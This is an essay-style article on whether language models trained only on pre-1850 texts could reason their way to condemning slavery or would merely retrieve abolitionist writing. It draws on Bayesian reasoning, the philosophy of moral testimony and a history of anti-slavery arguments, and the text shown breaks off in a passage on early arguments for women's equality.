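# Telling moral reasoning from repeated dissent in language models trained on historical texts

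## Why a historical model that condemns slavery may prove little

A period-trained model (also called a vintage, historical or time-locked model) is a language model trained from scratch only on texts written before a chosen cutoff date. Historians hope to use such models to explore the language and assumptions of a past age, and computer scientists use them to test what a model can work out beyond its training texts. Some researchers want to extend the second use to morality. Nearly everyone today condemns slavery, which most large societies in recorded history accepted. A model trained only on texts from the age of slavery might therefore reach a moral conclusion that its age had not.

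Suppose someone trains a model on English and American texts from before 1850, asks it whether slavery is wrong, and gets the answer yes. Abolitionists had been publishing sermons, pamphlets and newspapers for decades by then, and many of these would be in the training texts. The model may have answered yes because the reasons favour it, or because it was reproducing what abolitionists wrote, and the answer alone doesn't show which. The experiment is hard to interpret because of this contemporaneous dissent, meaning arguments against a practice that people had already written down while most people at the time accepted it.

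### What a model learns from old text

A language model is a program for predicting text. During training it receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine those probabilities, so that the word that did come next would have scored a little higher. After many billions of such adjustments, the model can write as well as predict. It writes one word at a time, usually picking each word at random in proportion to its probability, so the same question can get a yes one time and a no the next. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* gives the usual lay account, in which the model calculates the most likely next word, and this leaves out the randomness.

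This first stage produces a base model. In his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans said that developers train a base model "to imitate text, not to say true things". The texts disagree with each other, so the model reproduces a range of views rather than a single opinion. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, an essay in the newsletter Res Obscura, describes talking to such a model as talking to "a simulated collectivity" rather than to any one person.

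The voice a historical model produces depends heavily on the prompt, and also on the model. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a set of models trained on Polish texts from before 1918. When the researchers prompted two of them with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", both continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller model, with 107 million parameters, produced the hostile stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one, with 349 million, wrote in the style of a demographic study and made up the statistics, which put 700,000 foreign Jews in the province but, three lines away, only 82,000 Jews in total. When the prompt was a neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice. These are single samples, and the researchers conclude from the first prompt only that naming the topic can draw out the period's way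 of discussing it.

That modest finding matters a good deal for slavery, because the people who wrote down the question "Is slavery wrong?" before 1850 were mostly abolitionists and the defenders of slavery who were answering them. People who wrote planters' ledgers or notices of sale took slavery for granted and didn't raise the question there. So a researcher who asks it in those words prompts the model to draw on the texts where dissent is most common. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 of every 100 texts that touch on slavery accept it without comment. A model that only imitates its training texts could still condemn slavery more often than not, because the other five contain nearly all the passages in which anyone asks whether it is wrong.

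Most people only use language models that have been through post-training, a later stage that turns a text-predictor, called the base model, into something that answers questions. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, released both versions of a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English texts from before 1931. Post-training narrows the model's range of voices to something closer to one speaker, which makes it easier to ask a moral question, but the examples used in post-training also influence the answer.

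Telling a present-day model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff does not reliably remove its later knowledge, as Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments*. For example, in a sample from *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o explains how "cold light" helps wildlife photographers. Such a slip would invalidate a moral test, because a modern model condemns slavery as a matter of course. Researchers have therefore trained a small family of models on old text alone. The ones compared in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) have cutoffs from 1875 to 1930 and range from 340 million parameters to talkie's 13 billion.

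A model trained on old text is not a sample of the population of the period the text comes from, because only a minority of people wrote, and enslaved people wrote least of all. Yakura and colleagues tested whether contact with talkie would change how 240 people pictured the past, and they state that such contact does not establish what people of the period believed.

### Why anyone wants the test

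The motive comes from advanced AI. If a machine is going to act on moral values, somebody has to choose them, and whoever does will have the blind spots of their own time. To get around this, the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that the machine work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act on that. Tarleton (2010), in a paper also titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, restates the idea as a system for discovering which goals we would want on reflection, instead of a moral theory that programmers write in by hand.

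In Yudkowsky's small example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without getting him the diamond, and it takes very little extrapolation to see that he "would want" box B. Yudkowsky's large example is slavery. He wanted the machine to extrapolate our moral growth far enough to reach the "gasp of horrified realization" at some ordinary practice of today that later people will see as we see slavery.

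Yudkowsky considers checking such a machine before relying on it, either by letting the programmers look at the result first or by appointing a "Last Judge" who looks and returns a single yes or no. But he suggests that if people in the America of 1800 were shown the America of 2000, many would be appalled. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. Similarly, a present-day judge who is horrified by the machine's conclusions may have caught an error, or may be as mistaken as those people in 1800.

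History offers a check that avoids the difficulty, because we already know which moral views came after 1800. A researcher can train a model on texts up to some past date and give it an idealizing prompt, an instruction to answer as a person would after full information, impartial reflection and careful argument. The researcher then compares the answers with later consensus, the moral view that came to prevail after the cutoff. If the prompt moves a model of 1850 most of the way to the views of 1950, that is some reason to take the procedure seriously when it is used on a model trained on today's texts. It is also worth knowing if the model only restates the prejudices of 1850 in better prose. Later consensus is used here only to score the answers. Nobody has shown that it is the moral truth, and Yudkowsky's own argument rests on the assumption that our descendants will find fault with it.

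The general idea of testing methods this way comes from Evans, who borrowed the word backtesting from finance, where analysts try out a trading strategy on past prices. In *Vintage Large Language Models* he imagines a model with a cutoff of 2019 forecasting the next five years, including the pandemic, and another with a cutoff of 1989 reinventing the web or quantum computing. A model of 1600 might try to discover Newton's laws. All his test cases are forecasts or inventions, and none is moral. Levine and colleagues take the same approach with talkie. They measure how surprising descriptions of later events are to the model and ask whether such models could invent the helicopter or learn to program in Python.

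*ProgressGym* (2024) used 18 historical language models and nine centuries of text to try to have algorithms learn "the mechanics of human moral progress". The motivation was a fear that AI systems trained on today's values would help lock in today's mistakes. But learning how opinion has changed is a different skill from judging reasons. A model could detect that opinion was turning against slavery, project the trend forward, and condemn slavery on that basis without weighing any of the arguments.

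The test also loses its main safeguard when it moves from inventions to morals. Levine and colleagues call vintage models "contamination-free by construction", which is nearly right for their purposes. The patent for Sikorsky's helicopter dates from 1935, so a 1930 cutoff excludes it. But abolitionists had to argue against slavery before it could be abolished, so even a perfectly enforced cutoff would leave their arguments in the training data. The same is true of most reforms that anyone would think of using as a test.

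### Retrieval, selection and derivation

What might be going on inside a model whose answer condemns slavery? Three words help to keep the possibilities apart.

Retrieval means giving a moral verdict because texts in the training data state it. For example, a model might be trained on an abolitionist newspaper that calls slavery a sin, and then say the same when a researcher's question resembles the text that leads up to such statements. A verdict paraphrased from forty pamphlets is also retrieval, even if it copies none of them word for word.

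Selection means favouring the better-reasoned dissenting views in the training texts, regardless of how often each view appears. Suppose the texts contain the argument that a man cannot own another because each has the same claim to the fruits of his labour, along with an equally common but badly argued complaint against another institution of the day. A model that selects would condemn slavery but not adopt the complaint, and it would still condemn slavery if abolitionist texts were ten times rarer.

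Derivation means using premises in the training texts to reach a conclusion that none of those texts states. For example, a library with every criticism of slavery removed would still include the principle, common in sermons and law books, that nobody should suffer for an offence he did not commit. It would also include the fact that the children of slaves are slaves from birth. A model that concluded from these that hereditary slavery is unjust would have derived that conclusion.

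Selection and derivation are both extrapolation, which means reaching a verdict because reasons support it. Selection is the weaker form because someone else has already thought of the view.

Nielsen (2026), in *The Unimagined Good*, makes nearly the same distinction for human beings. His example is Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop who in 379 gave what Nielsen calls the first known unequivocal condemnation of slavery. Gregory started from premises his congregation accepted, that human beings are made in God's image and that God does not enslave what is free, and concluded that a slaveholder sets his own power above God's. Gregory found a new view and, in Nielsen's words, "did not select the right view of slavery from the views available". Nielsen doubts that such discoveries usually run tidily from premises to conclusion. He describes reasoning that also runs the other way, as when later thinkers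 took Gregory's conclusion seriously and then found other grounds for it. So derivation as defined above is probably neater than what moral pioneers actually do. It also seems to be rare. By Nielsen's account the world took about another 1,200 years to rediscover the idea, although the premises were available in every church, so a model that fails to derive it fails where most people also did.

Asking the model for its reasons does not settle which process produced the verdict, because abolitionists printed their arguments along with their conclusions, and a model can retrieve an argument as easily as a slogan. Yudkowsky's *Archimedes's Chronophone* imagines a telephone to ancient Syracuse that transmits the caller's way of thinking instead of his words. If a modern caller recommends whatever his own culture recommends, Archimedes hears him recommend whatever Syracuse recommends. If the caller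 builds a careful philosophical case for equality before the law, knowing from the start that this must be his conclusion, Archimedes hears an equally careful case for the privileges of wealthy male landowners. Someone looking for ways to persuade people against slavery already opposes it, so the search cannot explain how anyone first came to oppose it.

Retrieval can be defined by what the process that produced the condemnation would produce from different training texts. If the process continues a passage the way texts on that subject usually continue, then training it on texts without abolitionists would yield an equally fluent defence of slavery. A process that responds to reasons should be more likely to still condemn slavery, as long as the texts still contain the premises. A single verdict from a single model doesn't show what the same process would produce from other texts.

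### How much one condemnation is worth

The weakness of the bare verdict can be put in numbers. All the figures that follow are invented for illustration; nobody has measured them.

Let there be two hypotheses about a model, that it extrapolates on the question of slavery and that it retrieves. Real models may well do some of each, but two pure types are enough to show the point. The evidence is one answer condemning slavery. Bayes' rule says how far the answer should shift belief:

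odds after the answer = odds before × (chance of a condemnation if the model extrapolates ÷ chance of a condemnation if it retrieves)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, both hypotheses predicted the answer about equally well, so the answer is almost no evidence for one over the other, however striking it sounds.

Now suppose the training texts include abolitionist writing, and that an extrapolating model condemns slavery 80% of the time and a retrieving one 60%. The ratio is 80 ÷ 60, or 1.33. If someone starts at even odds that the model is extrapolating, a condemnation moves them to 1.33 to 1, a probability of 57%. If the texts contain no such dissent, both rates fall, because even a model that follows reasons does worse when nobody has laid them out for it. Suppose the rates are then 40% for the extrapolating model and 4% for the retrieving one. The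 ratio is now 10, and the same condemnation moves even odds to 10 to 1, or 91%.

| Invented figures | Dissent in the texts | Dissent absent |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating model condemns slavery | 80% | 40% |
| Retrieving model condemns slavery | 60% | 4% |
| Likelihood ratio of a condemnation | 1.33 | 10 |
| Probability of extrapolation after a condemnation, starting from 50% | 57% | 91% |
| The same, starting from 10% | 13% | 53% |
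| Probability of extrapolation after an answer that does not condemn, starting from 50% | 33% | 38% |

Removing the dissent from the training texts makes for a better experiment, even though the model will usually fail to condemn slavery. In the right-hand column, even an extrapolating model fails six times in ten. Condemnations are common in the left-hand column under both hypotheses, so they do little to distinguish between them, though a researcher hoping for a good demonstration would be tempted by that design. The last row shows that a failure to condemn is weak evidence in either design, so an experimenter who removes the dissent and gets a defence of slavery has learned little.

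Asking the model the same question repeatedly shows how often it condemns slavery, but not why. Suppose the model in the left-hand column condemns slavery in 16 of 20 independent answers. Multiplying the ratios together gives about 6.2, which raises even odds to 86%. But this calculation assumes that a retrieving model trained on the same texts would condemn slavery exactly 60% of the time. The true rate depends on which newspapers were scanned and how the researcher worded the question. With a few more abolitionist papers in the training data, retrieval alone might produce a rate of 80%, and 16 out of 20 would then be the expected result.

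A better test therefore needs a higher ratio, and researchers can raise it most by lowering the denominator, the retrieving model's rate. They can remove the dissent from the training texts or choose a moral question that nobody debates in them. Either way, a retrieving model has little to retrieve, so its rate stays low however the question is worded.

It will not stay at zero, partly by chance and partly because of leakage, meaning information or values from after the cutoff that enter the model through misdated texts, later prefaces or modern tools used in training. Levine and colleagues found some in their own model, talkie, whose texts should all predate 1931. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal legislation. A few pages of later moral opinion could similarly distort a test on slavery. If they raised the retrieving model's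 rate from 4% to 20% and left the other rate at 40%, the likelihood ratio would drop from 10 to 2, and a condemnation would move even odds to 67% instead of 91%.

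## Philosophical arguments about what would count as reasoning beyond one's sources

Weighing extrapolation against retrieval only makes sense if a language model can do both, and some people think it can't extrapolate. On their view, extrapolation has a prior probability of zero, so by Bayes' rule no answer the model gives about slavery can raise it.

### Recombined text

Popular Science quotes the newsletter writer Adam Mastroianni, who imagines giving a super-smart AI everything known in ancient Greece and asking it how to land on the moon. The AI replies that nobody can, because "The moon is a god floating in the sky."

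The example is stronger because the machine is super-smart. If most Greek texts treat the moon as a god, a model that describes it as a god will predict them better than one that describes it as a ball of rock. A larger model predicts the texts better still, so its extra capability makes it reproduce Greek errors more faithfully. By the same reasoning, a better model of texts from 1850 reproduces the views of 1850 more faithfully, including those on slavery.

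But Greek texts disagreed about the moon. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates' accuser says Socrates believes the moon is earth, and Socrates answers that the man must be thinking of Anaxagoras, whose books are cheap. Mastroianni's AI would have had dissent to draw on, just as a model trained on texts from 1850 would have abolitionist writing.

The main objection is that recombined text can still be new. Popular Science allows that a model might "synthesize" researchers' predictions as well as repeat them. A valid argument adds nothing to its premises, yet people can have all the premises for centuries before anyone writes down the conclusion. Euclid's proofs also recombine his starting assumptions.

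Someone who holds the recombination view can accept this and still ask why a model would ever write the new conclusion instead of the familiar one. Some evidence supports their doubt. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gave moral dilemmas to 13 models and sorted their explanations by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Human adults mostly argue at stage 4, which appeals to law and social order. The models clustered at stages 5 and 6, which appeal to social contracts and universal principles, and some of them gave these high-stage justifications for low-stage choices of action. The paper calls its hypothesis "moral ventriloquism". However, these were present-day models, and post-training may have taught them to argue in this elevated style. People also act below their stated principles. The mismatch is good evidence that a model's stated reasons may not be the ones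 behind its choice, but it is much weaker evidence that no model could reason.

### Consequences that nobody drew

Nobody accepts everything that follows from their beliefs, and a library written by thousands of people contains premises that no single reader has considered together. Suppose a library has pamphlets arguing that nobody should have to pay a tax unless they can vote for the people who impose it. It also has tax rolls that list widows who own land, and election laws that admit only men. By the pamphlets' principle, the widows are taxed unjustly, even if no pamphlet mentions them. This is a reason to think a model trained on the library could derive moral conclusions that none of its texts state.

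A person who sees where the premises lead can always give one of them up instead of accepting the conclusion. A defender of the all-male vote could say that the principle about taxes was meant only for men. It is inconsistent to keep the principle, the tax on widows and the election law together, but logic alone doesn't determine which has to go. Period texts also already contain many such exceptions, because people who benefited from a practice had good reason to write them down.

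Some exceptions are worse than others, however. If the defender says that a wife needs no vote because her husband votes for the household, his argument doesn't cover widows. If he then claims that women can't manage serious affairs, the tax rolls show a widow running an estate. Each repair needs a further claim, and the library contains evidence against some of those claims. A model could in principle keep track of this and notice that one position requires many more claims that conflict with the evidence than the other does. But it would then be judging which of the available positions has the better reasons, so derivation seems to depend on the same skill as selection.

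### Choosing among the dissenters

Any period with printing presses has many dissenting causes. Suppose a library contains twenty of them, and later generations adopted five. A model that chose five at random would have a 1 in 15,504 chance of picking exactly those five. A model that did pick them would have achieved something, even though every cause was already in print. Most people who opposed slavery in 1850 had not thought of the idea themselves, and we still give them credit for opposing it.

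Scientific American reports a concern that AI systems may prefer the kinds of moral reasoning most common in their training data. If the five winning causes all happened to use a popular style of argument, a model could pick them by that style rather than blindly or through good judgment. This problem is manageable, since a researcher can look for badly reasoned causes that used the same style.

A deeper objection is that "the right five" may only mean the five we inherited. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, describes a Random Walk Theory on which a culture's values are 26 settings, each between −1 and +1, that drift at random. People at the end of the walk will see progress when they look back, because they judge the past by their own settings. On the rival Arc of History Theory, the settings tend to move toward correct values. If the correct value of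 one setting is +0.8, cultures that start at −0.6 should tend to move toward it, and cultures already near it should tend to stay. Schwitzgebel proposes surveying many cultures over centuries to see which pattern holds, but says this would be difficult to do well.

The selection view has a reply here that doesn't need the survey. If values drift at random, the texts of 1850 contain little information about which causes would win by 1950, so a model that kept picking the winners, without leakage, would be some evidence against the random walk. It would not be conclusive, because Schwitzgebel allows that random trends may have temporary inertia lasting decades or even centuries, and a model could pick up on a trend. It also would not establish that the winners were morally right, since the model and later generations might share a taste.

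### Human reformers read books too

It may be unfair to ask a machine to go beyond its sources when human reformers did not. Gregory of Nyssa, for example, took his premises about God and human freedom from scripture. The philosopher Erich Matthew Jones argues that we should take seriously the possibility that testimony, meaning what other people tell us, is the only foundational source of justification for moral belief. If testimony is the only such source, a model that inherits its moral starting points from texts is in the same position as everyone else.

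The natural objection is that people have more than testimony. An enslaved man could object to his own enslavement without having read an argument against it. Paulina Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, stresses that first-personal experience is important for moral understanding. A period-trained model has no experience of hunger or of being sold, only other people's reports of them. Whether reports are enough is disputed, but reformers who had never been enslaved relied on them heavily.

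It is unfair to require a model to form moral views without drawing on earlier texts, since no human would pass that test. We can still ask the model to show that reasons affect its verdicts, as we can ask of a human reformer. Humans also can't have inherited all their moral views, because at some point somebody turned against slavery without having been told to.

### Sending a procedure into the past

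Yudkowsky's *Archimedes's Chronophone* (2007) is about how that first step could happen. In it, a caller wants to improve history by giving Archimedes good advice, but the chronophone transmits only the caller's way of thinking.

The caller first recommends votes for women. Archimedes hears a recommendation to install a virtuous tyrant like Hiero II, who gave Syracuse fifty years of peace, because that is the advice someone in Syracuse would reach by looking up approved views. Presenting the advice as a philosophical argument does not help, as the case for the landowners' privileges showed. When the caller then says that the Earth circles the Sun, Archimedes hears that the Sun circles the Earth, because the device's output does not depend on which claim is true.

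Next he tries to send the scientific method, since that is how people got from one astronomy to the other. But respect for the scientific method is also an approved view today, so it comes out as a passage from Plato's *Republic* that scoffs at anyone who hopes to learn by looking at things. Leading Archimedes to the method by small steps fails too, because the caller knows where the steps lead, unlike the people who first developed it.

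Real doubt does get through. If the caller has ever seriously suspected that the scientific method is flawed, he can talk about that, and Archimedes will hear doubts about deferring to authority. If he only pretends to doubt it, Archimedes will hear questioning that ends by recommending deference. Yudkowsky's rule is that "to get nonobvious output, you need nonobvious input".

In comments on the essay, one reader proposed telling Archimedes that Democritus was right about atoms. The reply was that this relies on hindsight, so Archimedes would hear confirmation of an idea that had been controversial long before him but that everyone in his day accepted. Another reader thought it might work to send other people's ideas if the sender had grasped their merits by independent judgment. Both would be endorsing someone else's idea, but only the second would be selecting it on its merits, which is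 the sense of selection that matters here.

An experiment with a period-trained model has no such filter, so researchers have to do the chronophone's filtering themselves. If a researcher tells a model of 1850 to give equal weight to everyone's interests whatever their race, the instruction already contains most of the conclusion. An idealizing prompt should describe good thinking in terms that a slaveholder could have accepted before he saw where that thinking led. The researcher should also settle the wording before seeing the model's answers on slavery. Someone who tries thirty prompts and reports the one that produced abolitionism has chosen the prompt for its conclusion, even if it looks neutral.

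The essay also suggests giving the same prompt to a model trained on today's texts. If full information and impartial reflection lead that model to opinions that most educated people already hold, the prompt is probably just retrieving approved views, and we should expect it to retrieve the approved views of 1850 from a model of 1850. A procedure that could have discovered that slavery was wrong should also produce some unwelcome answers about the present. Unwelcome answers prove little by themselves, because an instruction to be contrary would produce them too.

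One reader of the essay objected that no unique relation exists between the rationalizations of one age and those of another, so the device could not work even in principle. Models trained on period texts partly avoid this problem. A researcher can train two models in the same way and give them the same prompt, so that only the texts differ. This gives "the same procedure" a fairly definite meaning, although a word such as "impartial" may have meant something else in 1850. The essay also treats each age as having one approved view, but a procedure as crude as "adopt the most respectable minority opinion" could lead a model trained on texts from 1850 to abolitionism without any of the doubt Yudkowsky has in mind.

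### Knowing that an act is wrong and understanding why

Philosophers have long debated taking moral views from others. Alison Hills made an influential contribution in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) and restated her account in a later survey, *Moral Testimony* (2013). In the survey, she asks whether it is acceptable to settle the ethics of eating meat by asking a friend and believing the answer. She calls a moral claim given without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals", pure moral testimony. She accepts that a person can gain knowledge from it, but says they usually can't gain moral understanding, which requires grasping the reasons the claim is true.

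Hills breaks this grasp into six abilities. In her notation, *p* is a moral claim and *q* is the reason it is true, while *p′* and *q′* are a similar but not identical claim and reason. For example, *p* could be "slavery is wrong" and *q* "it takes the fruits of a person's labour by force".

| Ability | A task for a model of 1850 | Could a retrieving model do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why *p* | Answer questions about the steps of an argument against slavery | Often, because critics and defenders discussed such arguments in print |
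| Explain why *p* in one's own words | Make the case without stock phrases | Yes, by paraphrasing |
| Conclude *p* from *q* | Say what the seizure of labour implies about slavery | Yes, because texts print the two together |
| Conclude *p′* from *q′* | Judge an unfamiliar practice that has a related fault | Much less easily |
| Given *p*, supply *q* | Say why slavery is wrong | Yes |
| Given *p′*, supply *q′* | Say why the unfamiliar practice is wrong | Much less easily |

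A researcher can turn all six into written tasks, but the four about slavery itself are nearly useless for detecting understanding in a model trained on abolitionist writing. The tasks about an unfamiliar practice are more informative.

The same split appears in a human case. Hills quotes the philosopher Karen Jones on Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism and racism but is bad at recognising them. He can identify flagrant examples, and can sometimes see a subtler one when somebody explains it, but he can't work out how to apply "sexist" or "racist" to the next subtle case. Jones thinks Peter should simply believe the women who tell him that a man is sexist, and Hills agrees that people with flawed judgment may do better to defer.

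For Hills, the person must have these abilities and must also judge that *p* and that *q* is why *p*. It is hard to say that a base model judges anything when its next sample may assert the opposite. Hills also holds that a virtuous person responds to moral reasons directly rather than through other people's judgments. No single written task can test for this in a model that can retrieve arguments as well as verdicts.

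Sliwa thinks Hills's account of understanding is too narrow. She takes moral understanding to be the ability to know right from wrong, not something separate from moral knowledge. On her view, researchers should care less about a model's explanations and more about whether it gets a wide range of cases right. This would change how they score a model, but Sliwa gives one correct verdict about slavery no more weight than Hills does.

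Lillehammer (2014), in *Moral testimony, moral virtue and the value of autonomy*, denies that moral testimony raises any distinctive puzzle and treats its legitimacy as partly a moral and political question. He may well be right about people, who can do well by deferring to good advisers. But the machine that motivates these experiments is supposed to find mistakes that all its sources share, which it can't do by deferring to them.

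### Right answers for the right reasons

Julia Haas and colleagues applied a similar distinction to language models in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham publication, draws on coauthor Joshua May, a philosopher, to describe the paper. It distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. May does not think that current systems have moral competence, though he says future ones might.

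*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the distinction between competence and performance comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language from the use of it in actual speech. Performance can understate a speaker's competence, since a tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar, but the worry with language models is that performance overstates it. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes it as imitating the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath.

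Haas and colleagues recommend asking models questions they have not seen, designed so that the familiar answer is wrong. One example involves artificial insemination and a complicated family tree. They also recommend changing details of a case to see whether the verdict changes. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when it protects a surprise party, so a competent model should change its verdict when that detail is added. It should not change its verdict when the lie is moved from a Monday to a Tuesday, since the day is morally irrelevant.

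Results so far depend a good deal on the task. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, found that models generally did better than non-expert humans on standard moral scenarios, but several did worse than the humans on new scenarios where the relevant facts were not pointed out. Newer models may do better.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the sceptics have underrated the models. They used dilemmas for which professional philosophers had written scoring rubrics listing the points a good analysis should cover. Free-form answers from three leading models scored between 68% and 72% against these rubrics. When Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write rubrics, as the philosophers had, the models' rubrics captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' content.

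This is a fair correction, but it helps less with the facsimile problem. A model with only 3 billion parameters captured 81%, although its free-form answers scored just 54%. A well-read imitator should be good at listing the considerations that people usually raise about a dilemma, and Zhu and Lazar themselves say that writing rubrics demonstrates the knowledge a model has. They also cite an experiment in which incidental emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in scenarios with little ambiguity. That is closer to what Haas and colleagues want to measure, because the verdicts changed while the reasons stayed the same.

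### Two counterfactual questions

A model that condemns slavery can be said to extrapolate if it meets two conditions. It would still condemn slavery if its training texts contained the premises but nobody had written the verdict, and it would change its verdict if the reasons changed.

Both questions are needed. The figures below are invented, and show how often three imaginary models would condemn a practice.

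| Model | Slavery, with abolitionist texts | A paid servant who is free to leave, same texts | Slavery, if nobody had condemned it in print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats what it has read | 60% | 3% | 4% |
| Condemns whatever it is asked about | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Follows reasons | 80% | 5% | 40% |

A model that repeats its sources appears sensitive to reasons, because those texts condemn slavery and accept paid service. The repetition becomes visible only when the condemnations are missing. Retraining without the dissenting texts, which researchers call ablation, therefore directly tests whether a verdict depends on them. A model that condemns everything passes this test, but it fails when the servant is free to leave, because it condemns that arrangement too. Unfamiliar cases with altered reasons can detect this failure by testing whether the verdict changes when the reasons do.

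The survival question is too strict for selection, because there the verdict only has to survive the view becoming rare. Most human reformers would probably meet that weaker standard but fail the stricter one. Gregory would meet both if Nielsen is right about him.

Reasons and verdicts are also hard to separate in practice. A former slave's memoir both condemns slavery and describes what happened on a plantation. If an experimenter removes the memoir from the training data, the model loses the condemnation and also facts anyone would need to reach it independently. If the model then fails to condemn slavery, it may be unable to reason about it, or it may know too little about what slavery was like.

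## What dissent the historical record contains

To remove dissent from a collection of historical texts, a researcher first has to know what dissent it contains and how far back it goes. Arguments against slavery go back at least to the fourth century BC, and one of the earliest surviving reports of them comes from Aristotle, who defended slavery.

### Slavery, from Aristotle to Cugoano

In *Politics*, Aristotle mentions people who say that a master's rule over slaves is contrary to nature. They say that only law separates slaves from free people, and that this law is unjust because it interferes with nature. He adds that many jurists object to the custom by which prisoners of war belong to the victors. They hate the idea that greater strength could make one man another's owner. Aristotle names none of these people.

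Aristotle replies to critics of slavery that some people can follow reason in others but do not possess it themselves, and that slavery is good for them. But he concedes that slaves often have the bodies of free men, and that nobody can see the quality of a soul. A critic could use this against him, because if he is right, nobody can tell by looking who the natural slaves are. Since the *Politics* reports the critics' objection as well as his reply, a model trained on no other text about slavery would still have been trained on a condemnation of it and a reason for that condemnation.

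Gregory of Nyssa, the bishop whom Nielsen credits with the first unequivocal condemnation of slavery, gave several arguments against it in *In Ecclesiasten Homiliae*, a series of sermons on Ecclesiastes. He says that in Genesis God gives human beings rule over animals only, so a slaveholder is counting people among the cattle. He asks what price anyone could pay for a being who bears God's image, when scripture says that the whole world is not worth a human soul. He adds that master and slave breathe the same air, suffer the same illnesses and face the same judgment. In his view only a bill of sale separates them, and he asks what would be left of the master's claim if moths ate the document.

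One of Gregory's premises was wrong, though the rest of his argument doesn't depend on it. He says that a buyer must also take the property of the person sold, and that this would include all land and sea, because humans rule the earth. *Slavery as Foil* (Huffmaster, 2019) cites Lionel Wickham's observation that under Roman law the seller kept a slave's property unless the contract specified otherwise.

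Huffmaster's larger point is that Gregory never calls for abolition or tells his listeners to free their slaves at once. The verse he was explaining mentions slaves, and the sermon moves on to gold, moneylending, music and wine. So Gregory says that owning people offends God, but he doesn't say that the law should forbid it. A researcher has to decide which conclusion the model is supposed to reach, since the texts may contain one without the other.

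Few ancient writers shared Gregory's opposition to slavery. His brother, Basil of Caesarea, thought slavery benefited the slaves. Hart (2009), in *The 'Whole Humanity'*, writes that no other known ancient text condemns slavery as fiercely as Gregory's does.

In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent a petition against slavery to their local meeting of Quakers, a pacifist Protestant group. The *Germantown Protest* (1688) rests mainly on the Golden Rule, that we should treat others as we want to be treated, "making no difference of what generation, descent, or color they are". The petitioners remind readers how people at sea fear that a strange ship is Turkish and will carry them off as slaves. They argue that buying a stolen man is no better than stealing him, and that a colony which grants liberty of conscience ought to grant liberty of the body too. They also ask whether slaves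 have as much right to fight for their freedom as masters have to keep them enslaved, which is an awkward question for pacifists. According to the National Park Service (2025), the Quakers' Yearly Meeting voted to take no stand for or against slavery.

Benjamin Lay, in *All Slave-Keepers That keep the Innocent in Bondage, Apostates* (1737), repeats the Golden Rule and the comparison with the Turks. He had sailed with men who had spent 17 years as slaves in Turkey, and he thought Christians treated their slaves worse than the Turks did. He also accuses his fellow Quakers of contradicting themselves, because they refuse to bear arms or to pay those who do, yet justify wars by buying the captives. He objects that they keep the captives' children in slavery as well, without end.

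John Woolman, another Quaker, wrote in a gentler tone. His 1754 tract, *Recommended to the Professors of Christianity of Every Denomination*, starts from the premise that all nations are of one blood and subject to the same frailties, death and judgment. He thinks remembering this should make people feel each other's afflictions. Bryn Mawr College describes that tract and an official Quaker epistle of the same year, 66 years after the petition, as a turning point in the Quakers' public stance.

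In a second tract, *Some Considerations on the Keeping of Negroes* (1762), Woolman responded to a popular defence of slavery, which held that Africans had inherited a curse in Genesis on the family of Noah's son Ham. He argued that an innocent man should not lose his liberty, "the natural Right of human Creatures", for a sin his parents or Ham had committed. The argument that hereditary slavery punishes people for someone else's offence was therefore in print by 1762, and a model trained on the tract could repeat it without deriving it.

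Kidnappers seized Ottobah Cugoano as a boy on the coast of what is now Ghana, and he spent some months in slavery on Grenada before a merchant took him to England. His *Thoughts and Sentiments on the Evil of Slavery* (1787) treats slavery as the worst kind of robbery. He argues that poverty does not excuse robbery and that any laws slaveholders make among themselves are only honesty among thieves. He admits that Africans were the first to betray him, but replies that "if there were no buyers there would be no sellers". Unlike Gregory, he demanded both an end to the slave trade and freedom for all slaves.

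The Germantown petitioners relied on the Golden Rule, and Cugoano opened his book with it 99 years later. A model trained on texts up to 1850 would therefore have been exposed to it as a stock argument against slavery.

### Women's standing and foot-binding

François Poulain de la Barre's *On the Equality of the Two Sexes* (1673) applies Descartes's philosophy to women. Poulain argues that because the mind is distinct from the body, and the sexes differ only in their bodies, "the mind has no sex". He attributes women's lack of learning to custom and poor schooling, and concludes that women could serve as professors, judges and generals. He also tells readers to distrust what men have written about women, since men are both judges and parties in the case.

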